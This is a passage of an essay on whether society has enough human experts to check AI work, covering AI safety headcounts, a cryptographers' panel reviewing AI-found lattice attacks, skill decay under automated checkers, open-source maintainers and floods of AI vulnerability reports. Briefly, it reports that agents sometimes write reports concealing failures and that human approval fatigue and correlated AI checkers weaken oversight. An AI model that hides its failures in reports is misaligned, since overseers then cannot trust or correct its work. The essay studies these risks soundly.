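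Research on AI safety employs far fewer people. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worldwide worked on it full time, about 600 of them on technical problems. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government institutes that test advanced models, had around 100 technical staff in 2025. These counts are at least a year old, and the field has probably grown since.

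Reading every flag on Anthropic's main platform would take about as many people as worked on technical AI safety research worldwide in 2025. Reading every transcript would take 25 to 50 times the UK assurance workforce. A sampling team of 19 or a panel for the biggest decisions would be easy to staff. So whether AI needs more overseers than exist depends much more on which of these jobs society wants done than on the exact headcounts.

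Headcounts also overstate how much people can check, because attention wears out. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires. People who approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely, while the agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can follow. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't estimate how much capacity is lost. In Gan's example, if machines catch every error in their 20 percent but people catch only half the errors in the 40 percent they check, the system finds 40 percent of all errors instead of 60.

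The counts also understate the supply because most of the people who will check AI work don't have AI in their job titles. They are doctors, accountants, engineers, lawyers and programmers who know what a good answer looks like in their own fields. An AI safety researcher can't tell whether a patient's kidneys were failing before the scan, so the 296 audits in every 1,000 that Sonnet 5 can't be trusted with would go to clinicians, who already have patients to see.

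## Could a small group of experts be enough?

The best argument for a small community is that checking a shared result takes the same work whether ten people rely on it or ten million. Suppose AI moves more work into forms that need only one check, such as proofs, encryption standards and software libraries that thousands of companies reuse. A few very good people in each field could check these. They could also sample the rest, since a team of 19 can estimate an error rate at any volume. People who learn hard subjects for love or status would suit this work, because famous theorems and common standards are interesting and finding a mistake in one brings some fame. There would be no need to persuade a million people to train for jobs that no longer pay.

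### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the clearest shared standards for checking work, and computers can now do most of the checking. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table in the same way as the determinant, except that every term is added instead of half of them being subtracted. Roughly, it states that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the table's size.

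Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, a few axioms and earlier steps. It hardly matters how long the proof is or who wrote it.

People still have to check that the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. For example, if the Lean definition of "method" allowed only positive constants, no method could subtract anything, and the theorem would be a much weaker result that mathematicians proved in the early 1980s. Lean would still accept the proof. A reviewer should also look for extra axioms, which Lean can list. Reading the definitions takes far less time than reading the whole argument, but the reviewer has to know the subject well enough to notice that negative constants are missing.

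People must also judge what the result implies. VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP or show whether a bank's encryption is safe. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, warns that a formally verified proof may not have the security consequences people attribute to it. Knodel notes that even a proof that P = NP would affect cryptography only to the extent that it made the underlying problems quick to solve in practice.

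### The lattice panel

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that needed this kind of judgment. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and some lattice problems seem too hard even for future quantum computers. Two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on these problems being hard. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of them in far fewer steps than expected, at least for very large grids.

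In simplified form, the number of steps grows like this:

> steps ≈ n^(c × log₂ n)

In this formula, n is the size of each structured block in the grid, and c is a constant that the general result does not determine. Both standards use n = 256. If c were 1, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps, about 18 billion billion, and the standards would need replacing. If c were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, which is infeasible. The theorem would be true either way, so someone had to work out how many steps the attack would actually take.

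The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, did so. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards. The panel also noted that the speedup appears as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. It expects better versions of the attack and can't yet tell whether they will threaten real systems. Meanwhile, it advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards.

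The panel has 21 members. CIRG lists 17 of them with only university or public research institute affiliations, including MIT, EPFL in Switzerland and Inria in France. The other four are listed with companies (IBM, the cryptography firms QEDIT and Duality Technologies, and the venture capital firm a16z), and two of the four also hold university posts. Members serve in a personal capacity, and neither the list nor the assessment mentions a fee. They probably worked unpaid, as journal referees do, with a salary from elsewhere covering their time.

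The assessment took two weeks. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, and CIRG published its statement on the same day as the papers. Even if all 21 members had worked on nothing else during that time, which is surely an overestimate, they would have spent 1,680 hours. That work now benefits every user of the standards, whereas the same hours would cover only about 20,000 head CT scans at five minutes each, and the next 20,000 patients would need as many hours again.

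This is good evidence that a small unpaid group can do an important shared check quickly. Another case came in 2024, when the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack on lattices that would have been much more alarming if it had worked. Reviewers quickly found a fatal mistake in the ninth step, where Chen had treated a wave function as periodic when it wasn't (Schneier 2024, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*).

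The panel's independence is harder to assess. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, publicized the group, then clarified that it was not Anthropic's. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found that the group's website didn't explain how it chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, has since said that the organizers would like to turn it into an independent nonprofit, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written news item. For now the panel depends on AI companies to share their work with it. It has asked them to report the systems they tried and failed to break, as well as their successes.

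Sometimes the companies can't show the work to everyone. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They reported these to the US government and are consulting it on what to publish and when. Secrecy is sensible while defenders catch up, but it shrinks the already small pool of checkers by keeping the findings from most of the world's cryptographers.

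A shared check can also create a lot of work that each organization has to do for itself. These weaknesses don't affect the new standards, but every organization that uses the older methods has to find where its systems use them and replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline for doing so from several years away to the first half of 2027. Advice on how to do this can be shared. The day after the lattice papers came out, the security firm Trail of Bits published answers for people whose systems use the standards (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). But someone at each organization still has to apply the advice correctly.

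Small groups in every field could add up to a large number of experts. The 21 cryptographers can't judge a new drug-dosing formula or a bridge design. If AI work covered 5,000 specialties and each needed 20 such people, the total would be 100,000, though both numbers are guesses. The lattice panel was also easy to assemble because universities had been paying people to study lattices for decades. Most of its members are professors with students, and a society that kept only the panel would have nobody to replace them.

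### Why good tools can leave weak experts

A small group would have to rely heavily on automated checkers, and Gan and Gan explain why this could ruin the group's value as a backup. They model an organization whose staff use an automated checker that occasionally stops working. In each period, the organization decides how much to spend on training and how much routine work to leave to people, which is slower but keeps them in practice.

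Each source of evidence in the model has a score, and the scores add up. People without special training contribute 0.25. The checker contributes 2.25 if it is fairly weak and 16 if it is very good, and the staff's skill contributes an amount that depends on their practice and training. The total score determines the share of errors they catch, with false alarms on 5 percent of good work. These are the simulated results after the checker has worked without a break for a long time:

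| | Weaker checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | all | none |
| Score for staff skill | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

The organization with the better checker gives up practice because it adds little to the share of errors caught. With the weaker checker, raising the skill score from 0.48 to 5.12 increases that share from about 53 to 87 percent. With the better checker, the same improvement raises it only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent, and practice costs just as much.

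In the model, its managers foresee the loss of skill and bear all the losses from missed errors, so their choice isn't careless. Over a long history of working periods and interruptions, their organization misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weaker checker misses 15.0 percent. The better checker is therefore the right choice for anyone who cares only about the average.

The average assumes that errors are equally frequent whether or not the checker is working. During interruptions, the organization with the better checker misses 41.3 percent of errors and the other misses 23.0 percent. On these figures, the better checker becomes the worse choice once about 40 percent of errors occur during interruptions. That could happen if one software change both introduced bugs and left the checker unable to analyze the code, or if an attacker waited for an outage.

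Organizations that bear only part of the harm keep even less skill. With a checker of intermediate quality, an organization that bears all the harm catches 50 percent of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent.

All of this comes from a simulation. The closest real evidence is the colonoscopy study, in which doctors who had gotten used to AI found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before it arrived. That is the right thing to measure, but the study can't show that lost practice caused the decline, and the model depends on that being the cause.

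Research on pilots gives that step some support. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total flight experience of how well a pilot flew a manual approach. This weakens the case for relying on veterans, though regulators of pilots and reactor operators already require recent practice.

An organization could promise to retrain people when the checker fails. In the simulation, retraining starts at once, and the gap between the two organizations closes to 6 points after ten periods. But nobody can go back and catch the errors missed in the meantime. The recovery also depends on training taking effect by the next period. If training takes four periods and the organization loses a tenth of its skill in each, it has to start with 1.372 times the skill it needs, just as a field has to start with 137 experts to keep 100. If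 training takes eight periods, the organization has to start with about 2.1 times the skill it needs.

To catch half of all errors throughout a four-period wait, the organization would need a skill score of about 3.4, seven times the score kept by the organization with the better checker. The score needed would be lower if skilled help were already on its way. A small community would have another problem, because the same experts would have to do the emergency checks and teach the newcomers.

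The remedy may be inexpensive, however. Gan and Gan calculate that keeping enough skill at all times to catch half of all errors without the checker adds about 15 percent to the cost per period of the organization with the best checker. Its cost is still less than half that of the organization with the weakest checker. That organization can also tolerate more false alarms in an emergency. Flagging 20 percent of good work instead of 5 percent raises the share of errors it initially detects from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, but causes a lot of needless rechecking. Some services can stop until the checker is back.

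### When AI checks AI

If there are too few experts, the obvious backup for one AI checker is another AI checker. AI is good at some of this work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's researchers found the attack with Claude Mythos Preview. No production system was affected, so this one discovery could protect every future user.

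The lattice panel also used AI. CIRG discloses in a footnote that AI models, which it doesn't name, helped it to optimize Anthropic's attack and estimate how many operations the attack would take. An error shared by those models and the model that found the attack could have affected the assessment. This is less worrying because the estimate was over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which could be too high by a factor of a trillion, many times over, and the attack would still be impractical. The panel's members could also judge the estimate for themselves. Most uses of AI checkers have neither such a wide margin for error nor experts who can judge the result.

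Suppose each of two AI checkers misses 10 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1 percent. But if half of each checker's misses are errors that no similar model would notice, together they miss about 5.3 percent, and adding more checkers of the same kind cannot bring that below 5 percent. Proof-checking programs largely avoid this problem because they apply fixed rules and are not trained on the model's data.

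The answer depends mainly on how large the shared part is, and there is no general figure for that. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that problems can start before the final check. When an agent system has separate models for planning, acting and evaluating, their interaction can obscure critical information before any person sees the result. Agents also sometimes write reports that conceal failures, and an evaluator that reads only the report will miss them. Developers train models on human feedback, so Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if tired people approve bad work, the next model may learn to produce more of it.

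An organization can measure some of this overlap. Gan and Gan propose testing the staff alone, the checker alone and both together on new cases with known answers. If their evidence is independent, the two separate scores should add up to the joint score. A lower joint score suggests that they miss the same errors or that the staff defer to the checker. An organization could test two AI checkers the same way. The test needs a fair number of cases, since even 100 bad and 100 good ones leave a sizable margin of error.

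The known answers have to come from somewhere other than the checkers. Organizations can plant errors, but this measures only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. For the rest, experts have to work through real cases without help from the AI under test. Everyone who uses the same checker can learn from a good set of answers. But a tool that works in one hospital may fail on another's patients, or on the same hospital's patients a year later. Gan and Gan therefore recommend repeating the test on cases from current work, which requires people at each site, or within reach of it, who can still find the errors themselves.

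## How many people become experts without expecting to be paid for it?

Nobody counts the people who mastered a hard skill without expecting to be paid for it. Almost everyone who can check a drug trial or a cryptographic proof learned how while preparing for a job, and many of them couldn't say whether they would have learned it without that prospect. The closest evidence comes from people who turned down money or trained for careers with far fewer jobs than candidates.

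### What scientists give up to publish

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, a 2004 paper by the economist Scott Stern, estimated how much pay scientists give up for one non-market benefit, the freedom to publish. Some companies let their scientists publish, while others keep results secret and pay more. Many postdoctoral biologists had received several job offers, so Stern could compare what different employers offered the same person.

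Researchers have to compare offers to the same person because better scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose a star biologist can earn $140,000 at a secretive firm or $130,000 at an open one, and a weaker colleague can earn $110,000 or $100,000. Each would give up $10,000 to publish. But if the star takes the open job and the colleague takes the secretive one, the scientist who publishes will earn $20,000 more. Stern found the discount only when comparing offers to the same person.

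People vary widely around this average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. People who cared about recognition from peers or about contributing to society wanted more pay to give up publishing, while people who cared about money wanted less.

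These are survey answers, so respondents lost no money by insisting on being able to publish. Even actually accepting lower pay doesn't always reflect a non-market motive. Sauermann and Roach point out in *The Price of Silence*, an earlier study of 1,400 junior life scientists, that some people publish to improve their prospects. These scientists accept less now so that they can ask for more later or leave their employer.

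The discount is also much smaller than the whole salary. The star who gives up $10,000 still earns $130,000, and these studies give no evidence that the same person would do the job for $20,000. Non-market motives can let an employer hire more people for the same money, which is useful to a public body that wants to hire overseers but can't match private salaries.

The pay that AI researchers give up by staying in a university has risen steeply. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the US to census records of their jobs and pay. In 2001 the top 1 percent in industry earned about $595,000, against $301,000 for the top 1 percent in academia. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, adjusted for inflation. The share of AI researchers working in industry grew from 48 percent in 2001 to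 68 percent in 2019.

Nearly a third therefore stayed in academia, some of them giving up much higher pay. The sacrifice is smaller than the difference in salaries, because a growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs. Companies also attract researchers because they have the computers that the research needs. Those who left for good earned 63 percent more than similar researchers who moved between universities, and published 65 percent fewer papers. Many of them could presumably still find errors in an AI system, but they now work for the kind of company that an independent overseer would have to check.

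### More historians than history jobs

Humanities doctorates come closer to unpaid expertise, because many more people earn them than universities hire. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, in *Humanities research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex and major field*, gives the plans of 2,895 people who were finishing such a degree in 2024. About half had a definite job. Of those jobs, 69 percent were in academia, and 34 percent of the academic jobs were on the tenure track, the usual route to a permanent post. That works out to about 12 percent of the whole group, or 340 people, with a tenure-track job. Another 31 percent of the group were still looking for work or further study.

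The same calculation gives 47 percent for business doctorates, using data from the center's *Non-science and engineering research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*. Business schools awarded well under half as many doctorates as the humanities, but more of their graduates had a tenure-track job waiting.

History has some of the best figures. The American Historical Association (2026) counted 213 tenured and tenure-track posts on its job site in 2024–25, 20 percent fewer than the year before. In 2024, 668 new history PhDs reported their plans, about three for each post. Some posts are advertised elsewhere, but earlier graduates also apply. Waddell (2026) found in *Historians, PhDs and Jobs in 2026* that UK universities awarded 650 history PhDs in 2024/25 and employed 3,560 history staff. If the average historian keeps a post for 30 years, universities need about 120 replacements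 a year, so they train more than five PhDs for each opening.

This is fairly good evidence that people will spend years on a difficult subject when the odds of a career in it are poor. They may not have known the odds, though, since someone who finished in 2024 probably chose the subject around 2017. History hiring also collapsed in the 1970s, and the American Historical Association notes that the market took more than a decade to rebalance. Others knew the odds and hoped to be among the 12 percent, so they still had a career motive.

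Doctoral students also rely on somebody else's money. Even an applicant who would happily study without any prospect of a job needs a place, a supervisor and usually a stipend. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, Harvard planned to cut doctoral admissions in the arts and humanities by 60 percent for two years, and Yale planned a 13 percent cut in the humanities and social sciences.

The supply may already be shrinking. *New Data Shows Steep Decline in Humanities Ph.D.s in Last Decade* (Sanchez, 2026) reports a study that found 49 percent fewer humanities dissertations than in 2015. Federal figures look less dramatic. *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* shows a decline in humanities and arts doctorates over 20 years, but a rise of 39 between 2023 and 2024. The two sources may count different things, so the 49 percent figure calls for some caution.

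About one in 18 of the people who earned US doctorates in 2024 and reported their plans were humanities graduates. Over the previous 20 years, science and engineering doctorates grew by 65 percent and all others fell by 15 percent, while computer science went from 2 to 5 percent of the total. Research funding and foreign students account for some of that growth, so it doesn't measure the pull of salaries alone. Still, a society that relied on people's love of their subjects would have a different mix of experts. It might have plenty of people who could check an AI's account of the Reformation but too few who could check its software for calculating drug doses.

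### Unpaid work as an advertisement

Programmers who write free software do technical work that companies badly need, but they may be a weaker counterexample than they seem. Lerner and Tirole (2002) argued in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that much of this work is an investment. A programmer gives up time now and may later receive job offers, access to venture capital or the admiration of peers. They distinguish the career motive from the wish for admiration, but group them as a "signaling incentive" because both depend on an audience noticing good work.

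The incentive is stronger when the audience can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result reveals talent. Open-source code does well on all three. A stranger can read it, see who wrote it and judge whether the problem was hard. In a company, the code is usually secret and a manager may have made the important choices.

The theory also predicts which jobs volunteers will avoid. Lerner and Tirole expected weak incentives for easy-to-use interfaces, technical support and keeping new versions compatible with old ones, because other programmers aren't the main audience. Routine checking has a similar problem. A reviewer can build a reputation by finding a spectacular flaw, but most careful checks find nothing, and someone who approves a sound change after an hour of reading leaves the same record as someone who approves it after ten seconds.

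Lerner and Tirole based their account on four successful projects, including Linux and the Apache web server. Companies such as IBM had hired many skilled Apache contributors, and the founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had first shown their talent in open source. These examples don't show how common such career rewards are, because nobody studied the contributors who got nothing. The founders of three of the projects began by fixing problems they met at work, so their first motive was neither altruism nor advertising their skills.

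Hann and colleagues tested the idea on contributors to three Apache projects between 1998 and 2002. People who contributed more did not earn more, but those who reached a higher rank in the community earned 13 to 27 percent more, depending on the rank. That fits the theory, since employers can interpret a rank more easily than a long list of small fixes. But the abilities that earned people a higher rank might have raised their pay anyway.

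A study of academic AI research, where people also publish their work for anyone to use, deals better with this problem. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2020. It compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar referee scores, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms within three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, with the largest effect among students and postdocs.

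The result shows that employers reward open work, but it can't show why anyone wrote a paper, because authors who care only about knowledge would get the same career benefit. The later behavior of those who move is better evidence of their motives. Within five years they published about 57 percent less than researchers who had taken tenure-track jobs. Employers may have forbidden publication, but the researchers accepted those terms.

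If employers stop rewarding a skill, people will also stop doing unpaid work to display it. Studies of open-source contributors give only very wide limits for the loss. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck found 16 percent higher activity among developers who moved for a job. If that extra activity vanished, the loss would be about a seventh. That is probably too low for the long run, because it leaves out people who would never have learned to program without the prospect of a job. Losing everyone who named career as a reason in Gerosa and colleagues' survey would reduce the supply by two thirds, which is surely too high, since most also said they enjoyed the work.

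### A few people do most of it

Losing two thirds of the contributors might matter less if the remaining third had produced most of the value. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that if open-source software didn't exist and each company had to replace what it uses, companies would have to spend $8.8 trillion in total. About 5 percent of developers created 96 percent of this "demand-side value", so their work was worth about 450 times as much per person as everyone else's.

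The measure exaggerates differences in skill because it depends on how many companies use the code. Two equally good programmers will have very different scores if one of them wrote a library that every bank uses. But work is also concentrated among a few developers. Lerner and Tirole cite a study of Apache in which the top 15 developers made between 83 and 91 percent of the changes.

This supports the idea that a small community can produce a large public good. It also means that the number of people who say they contribute to open source is a poor measure of verification capacity, and that a project can look healthy while depending on a few overworked maintainers. The other 95 percent may still matter, since they presumably include some future members of the top 5 percent. At Apache, many more people reported problems than contributed changes. Noticing errors may therefore take many more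 people than fixing them, at least when the errors show up in ordinary use.

People kept learning chess after machines surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and any phone can now beat every human player. Chess nevertheless became more popular, and Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022. Only about 2,000 people are grandmasters, or one for every 50,000 of those accounts. Even a grandmaster who disagrees with a strong engine is nearly always wrong, and usually has to consult the engine to find out why. Enjoyment can therefore keep people playing chess without producing experts who can overrule the machine.

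### From a million hobbyists to 55 posts

A simple calculation gives some idea of how much checking enthusiasts could do. Every number in it is an assumption, chosen to be easy to follow:

> 1,000,000 hobbyists × 1% who reach expert standard × 10% who are willing to check × 100 hours a year = 100,000 hours a year

That is about 55 full-time jobs at 1,800 hours a year each. The volunteers could read the random sample of 3,000 transcripts a week described earlier for two AI companies, with some time left over. If they tried to read everything that Anthropic's monitors flag, at 15 minutes each, they would use up their year's hours in four weeks. There would also be only one volunteer for every five specialties if the 1,000 volunteers were spread evenly over 5,000 specialties.

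The formula only multiplies, so doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the numbers we know least about. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The ranges are also guesses, except that 250 hours matches the median of five hours a week that Gerosa and colleagues found among open-source contributors.

| Assumption | Low | High | Full-time posts |
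|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 300,000 | 3 million | 17 to 167 |
| Share who reach expert standard | 0.1% | 5% | 6 to 278 |
| Share of experts willing to check | 5% | 30% | 28 to 167 |
| Hours a year from each | 50 | 250 | 28 to 139 |

The share who reach expert standard makes the largest difference. It could be lower than 0.1 percent in fields where AI is very strong. If the standard were as rare as a grandmaster title is among Chess.com accounts, a million hobbyists would include 20 experts, and the two who were willing to check would together give 200 hours a year. That standard is too strict for most work, since a programmer can spot a serious bug without being among the best in the world. But the share depends on pay more than the others do. Many of today's hobbyist programmers are good because they program all day at work, and they would presumably be much worse if programming were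 only a hobby.

The total ranges from less than half of one post, with all four assumptions at their low ends, to 6,250 posts, with all four at their high ends. That range is too wide to show whether there would be enough overseers, but the calculation helps in comparing ways to get more of them. Raising the share of experts from 1 to 2 percent would add 100,000 hours of checking a year, but the 10,000 new experts would first have to study for 50 million hours if each needed 5,000, which is again a guess. Persuading a fifth of the existing experts to check, instead of a tenth, would add the same 100,000 hours without that study.

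## Can volunteers keep critical software safe?

Estimates of how much checking enthusiasts would do are mostly guesswork, but open-source software provides some data. Most commercial programs contain open-source components whose maintainers are often unpaid. Since spring 2026, these maintainers have had to judge large numbers of security reports produced with the help of AI tools. Most of the reports are accurate, a wrong decision can expose millions of strangers, and nobody can order a volunteer to read them. This is the closest thing to a real-world test of unpaid oversight. The test favors volunteers in one way, because a single repair to a common library protects everyone who uses it.

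### From a report to a fix

The best-documented case is curl, a program and code library that moves data over the internet. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions, printers and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg described what the security team, then seven experienced maintainers, did with each report:

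1. Someone replied, on average within an hour. Several members then read the claim, tried to reproduce the problem and questioned the reporter, which took anything from hours to several days. They dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to the public tracker.
2. If the flaw was real, they worked out with the reporter what triggers it and what an attacker could do with it. They rated it low, medium, high or critical and wrote a first patch.
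3. They put the patch into the public code. For a low or medium flaw they did this early and didn't mention security. For a worse one they waited until about 48 hours before a release, so that attackers had little time to study the change.
4. They wrote an advisory that named the affected versions, the exact change that introduced the mistake and the change that fixed it.
5. They gave the flaw a number in the CVE system, a public catalog of vulnerabilities, warned the makers of Linux distributions about a week ahead, and published everything with the release.

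In his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to judge, that better reports take longer, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. He also quotes the company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them took $128,000 of engineers' time, so each finding cost about nine cents to produce and $36 to judge.

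Better AI has made vulnerability reports harder to judge. Earlier AI reports often described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened, and a maintainer could reject them without much regret. According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), such reports have practically vanished since spring, although all of the hundreds of reports in the preceding few months involved AI. The new reports usually include a working demonstration of the problem, but they run to hundreds of lines, and AI tools, like human reporters, are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

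### Who gets paid for this

Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers for its 2024 *State of the Open Source Maintainer Report*. Sixty percent described themselves as unpaid hobbyists. About a quarter earned some of their income from maintaining software, and about one in eight earned most or all of it that way. Roughly 15 percent of all respondents were unpaid and wanted to stay that way.

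These answers predate the flood of AI reports, and they count every maintainer equally, however widely their projects are used. Since a few developers produce most of the value in open source, the share of important code maintained by paid developers could be much higher than 40 percent. Tidelift also found that paid maintainers were 55 percent more likely to follow key security practices. Tidelift had a commercial interest in that finding, and companies probably choose to pay for projects that are already well run, so the figure can't show how much of the difference was due to payment.

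### What happened to xz

The xz attack of 2024 showed how an outsider can exploit an unpaid maintainer's exhaustion. XZ Utils is a data-compression tool that most Linux systems include, and in 2022 Lasse Collin maintained it more or less alone. Several accounts, apparently fake, complained on the project's mailing list that updates were too slow and urged Collin to let someone else take over. Collin replied that this was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had been sending helpful patches since 2021, later gained the right to publish releases. In early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions containing a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run any command on some servers.

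Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the bad code that March. While measuring performance on a test machine, he noticed that remote logins took about half a second too long and used too much processor time. He traced the delay to the compression library and warned a public security mailing list. By then, the bad code had shipped only in test versions and a few fast-moving Linux distributions.

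One alert expert, Freund, was enough to protect everyone, but he had a salary, was looking for something else, and might have missed a backdoor that ran a little faster. The attack also makes it harder to rely on newcomers, because the person who most patiently offers to help a tired maintainer could be the attacker.

### The load on curl

Honest reports can exhaust people too. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost every day on them and wrote that he was worried about the health of the rest of the team.

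Companies buy support contracts that have let Stenberg work on curl full time since 2019, typically 50 hours a week, and have let some colleagues do the same, so Stenberg isn't a volunteer in the usual sense. Love of the work, pride and a sense of responsibility also motivate Stenberg, who would probably go on even if no employer could see, though surely not at 50 hours a week. The contracts also create an obligation, because customers are paying partly for a secure release.

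The reports kept coming faster. In the letter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, Stenberg reported about ten new ones a day over several days. If each took four hours, which is at the low end of "hours to days", handling a week of reports at that pace would take 280 hours, or seven people working full time. The team had seven members in 2025, not all of them full time, and Stenberg wrote in his letter of 16 October that one had just stepped down.

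### A month without reports

Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (June 2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports during July. The ordinary bug tracker stayed open, and customers with support contracts kept their full service. Anyone else with an emergency could buy a contract or wait until 3 August.

In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt less burdened. They reviewed proposed features that had been waiting, returned to neglected parts of the code and took holidays. No company signed up for support to keep its access, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried.

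That is one reading, but a company may also not know that its products contain curl, or may expect some other user to pay. The offer was a fairly good natural experiment in whether threatening to withdraw volunteer labor brings in money, and it did not for this project in this month.

When asked whether the pause had helped attackers, Stenberg wrote, "We don't know yet, but it would surprise me." Nobody has tied an attack to it. But in October the project fixed a flaw that Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) calls one of its worst vulnerabilities in a long time. When curl uploaded data over HTTP/2, it could keep using memory it had already freed, which might let a lucky attacker take control of the machine. Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026) lists versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0 as affected, so people were already running the flawed code in July. The pause delayed the fix only if someone was ready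 to report the flaw that month. Even so, the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that the pause did no harm, since a serious flaw was there to be found and attackers don't announce what they find.

The relief didn't last, either. By mid-September the project had published 45 vulnerabilities in 2026, with at least 20 more on the way, according to Stenberg's letter of 18 September. In May the team had forecast 55 for the whole year. It published 24 in October, and another 19 were waiting for the 9 December release, which would bring the year's total to about 88.

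In October the curl maintainers stopped trying to handle every vulnerability themselves. Under the policy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), anyone who finds a low- or medium-severity flaw now reports it publicly, and only more serious ones stay private. Attackers get slightly more time to study minor weaknesses, but outsiders can help assess and fix them. The team considered ignoring minor flaws but couldn't, because if curl declines to catalog a real vulnerability, someone else will do it through the CVE system's appeals process.

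### Thirty-eight thousand findings

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source code itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in November, with only 217 marked fixed. By its count, findings had grown by almost 12,000 since September and fixes by 15.

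Anthropic's own dashboard, which covers findings up to 2 November, breaks the total down like this:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

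Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that VulnCheck misreads these numbers. The 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", whereas Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck itself noticed a similar mismatch in September, when it noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches. Anthropic's count therefore rose by about 200 in the period when VulnCheck counted 15.

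Comparing the number of patches with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has sorted it. Maintainers have patched 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, which is under 2 percent of all the candidates. Both critics have a commercial interest in the subject, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service.

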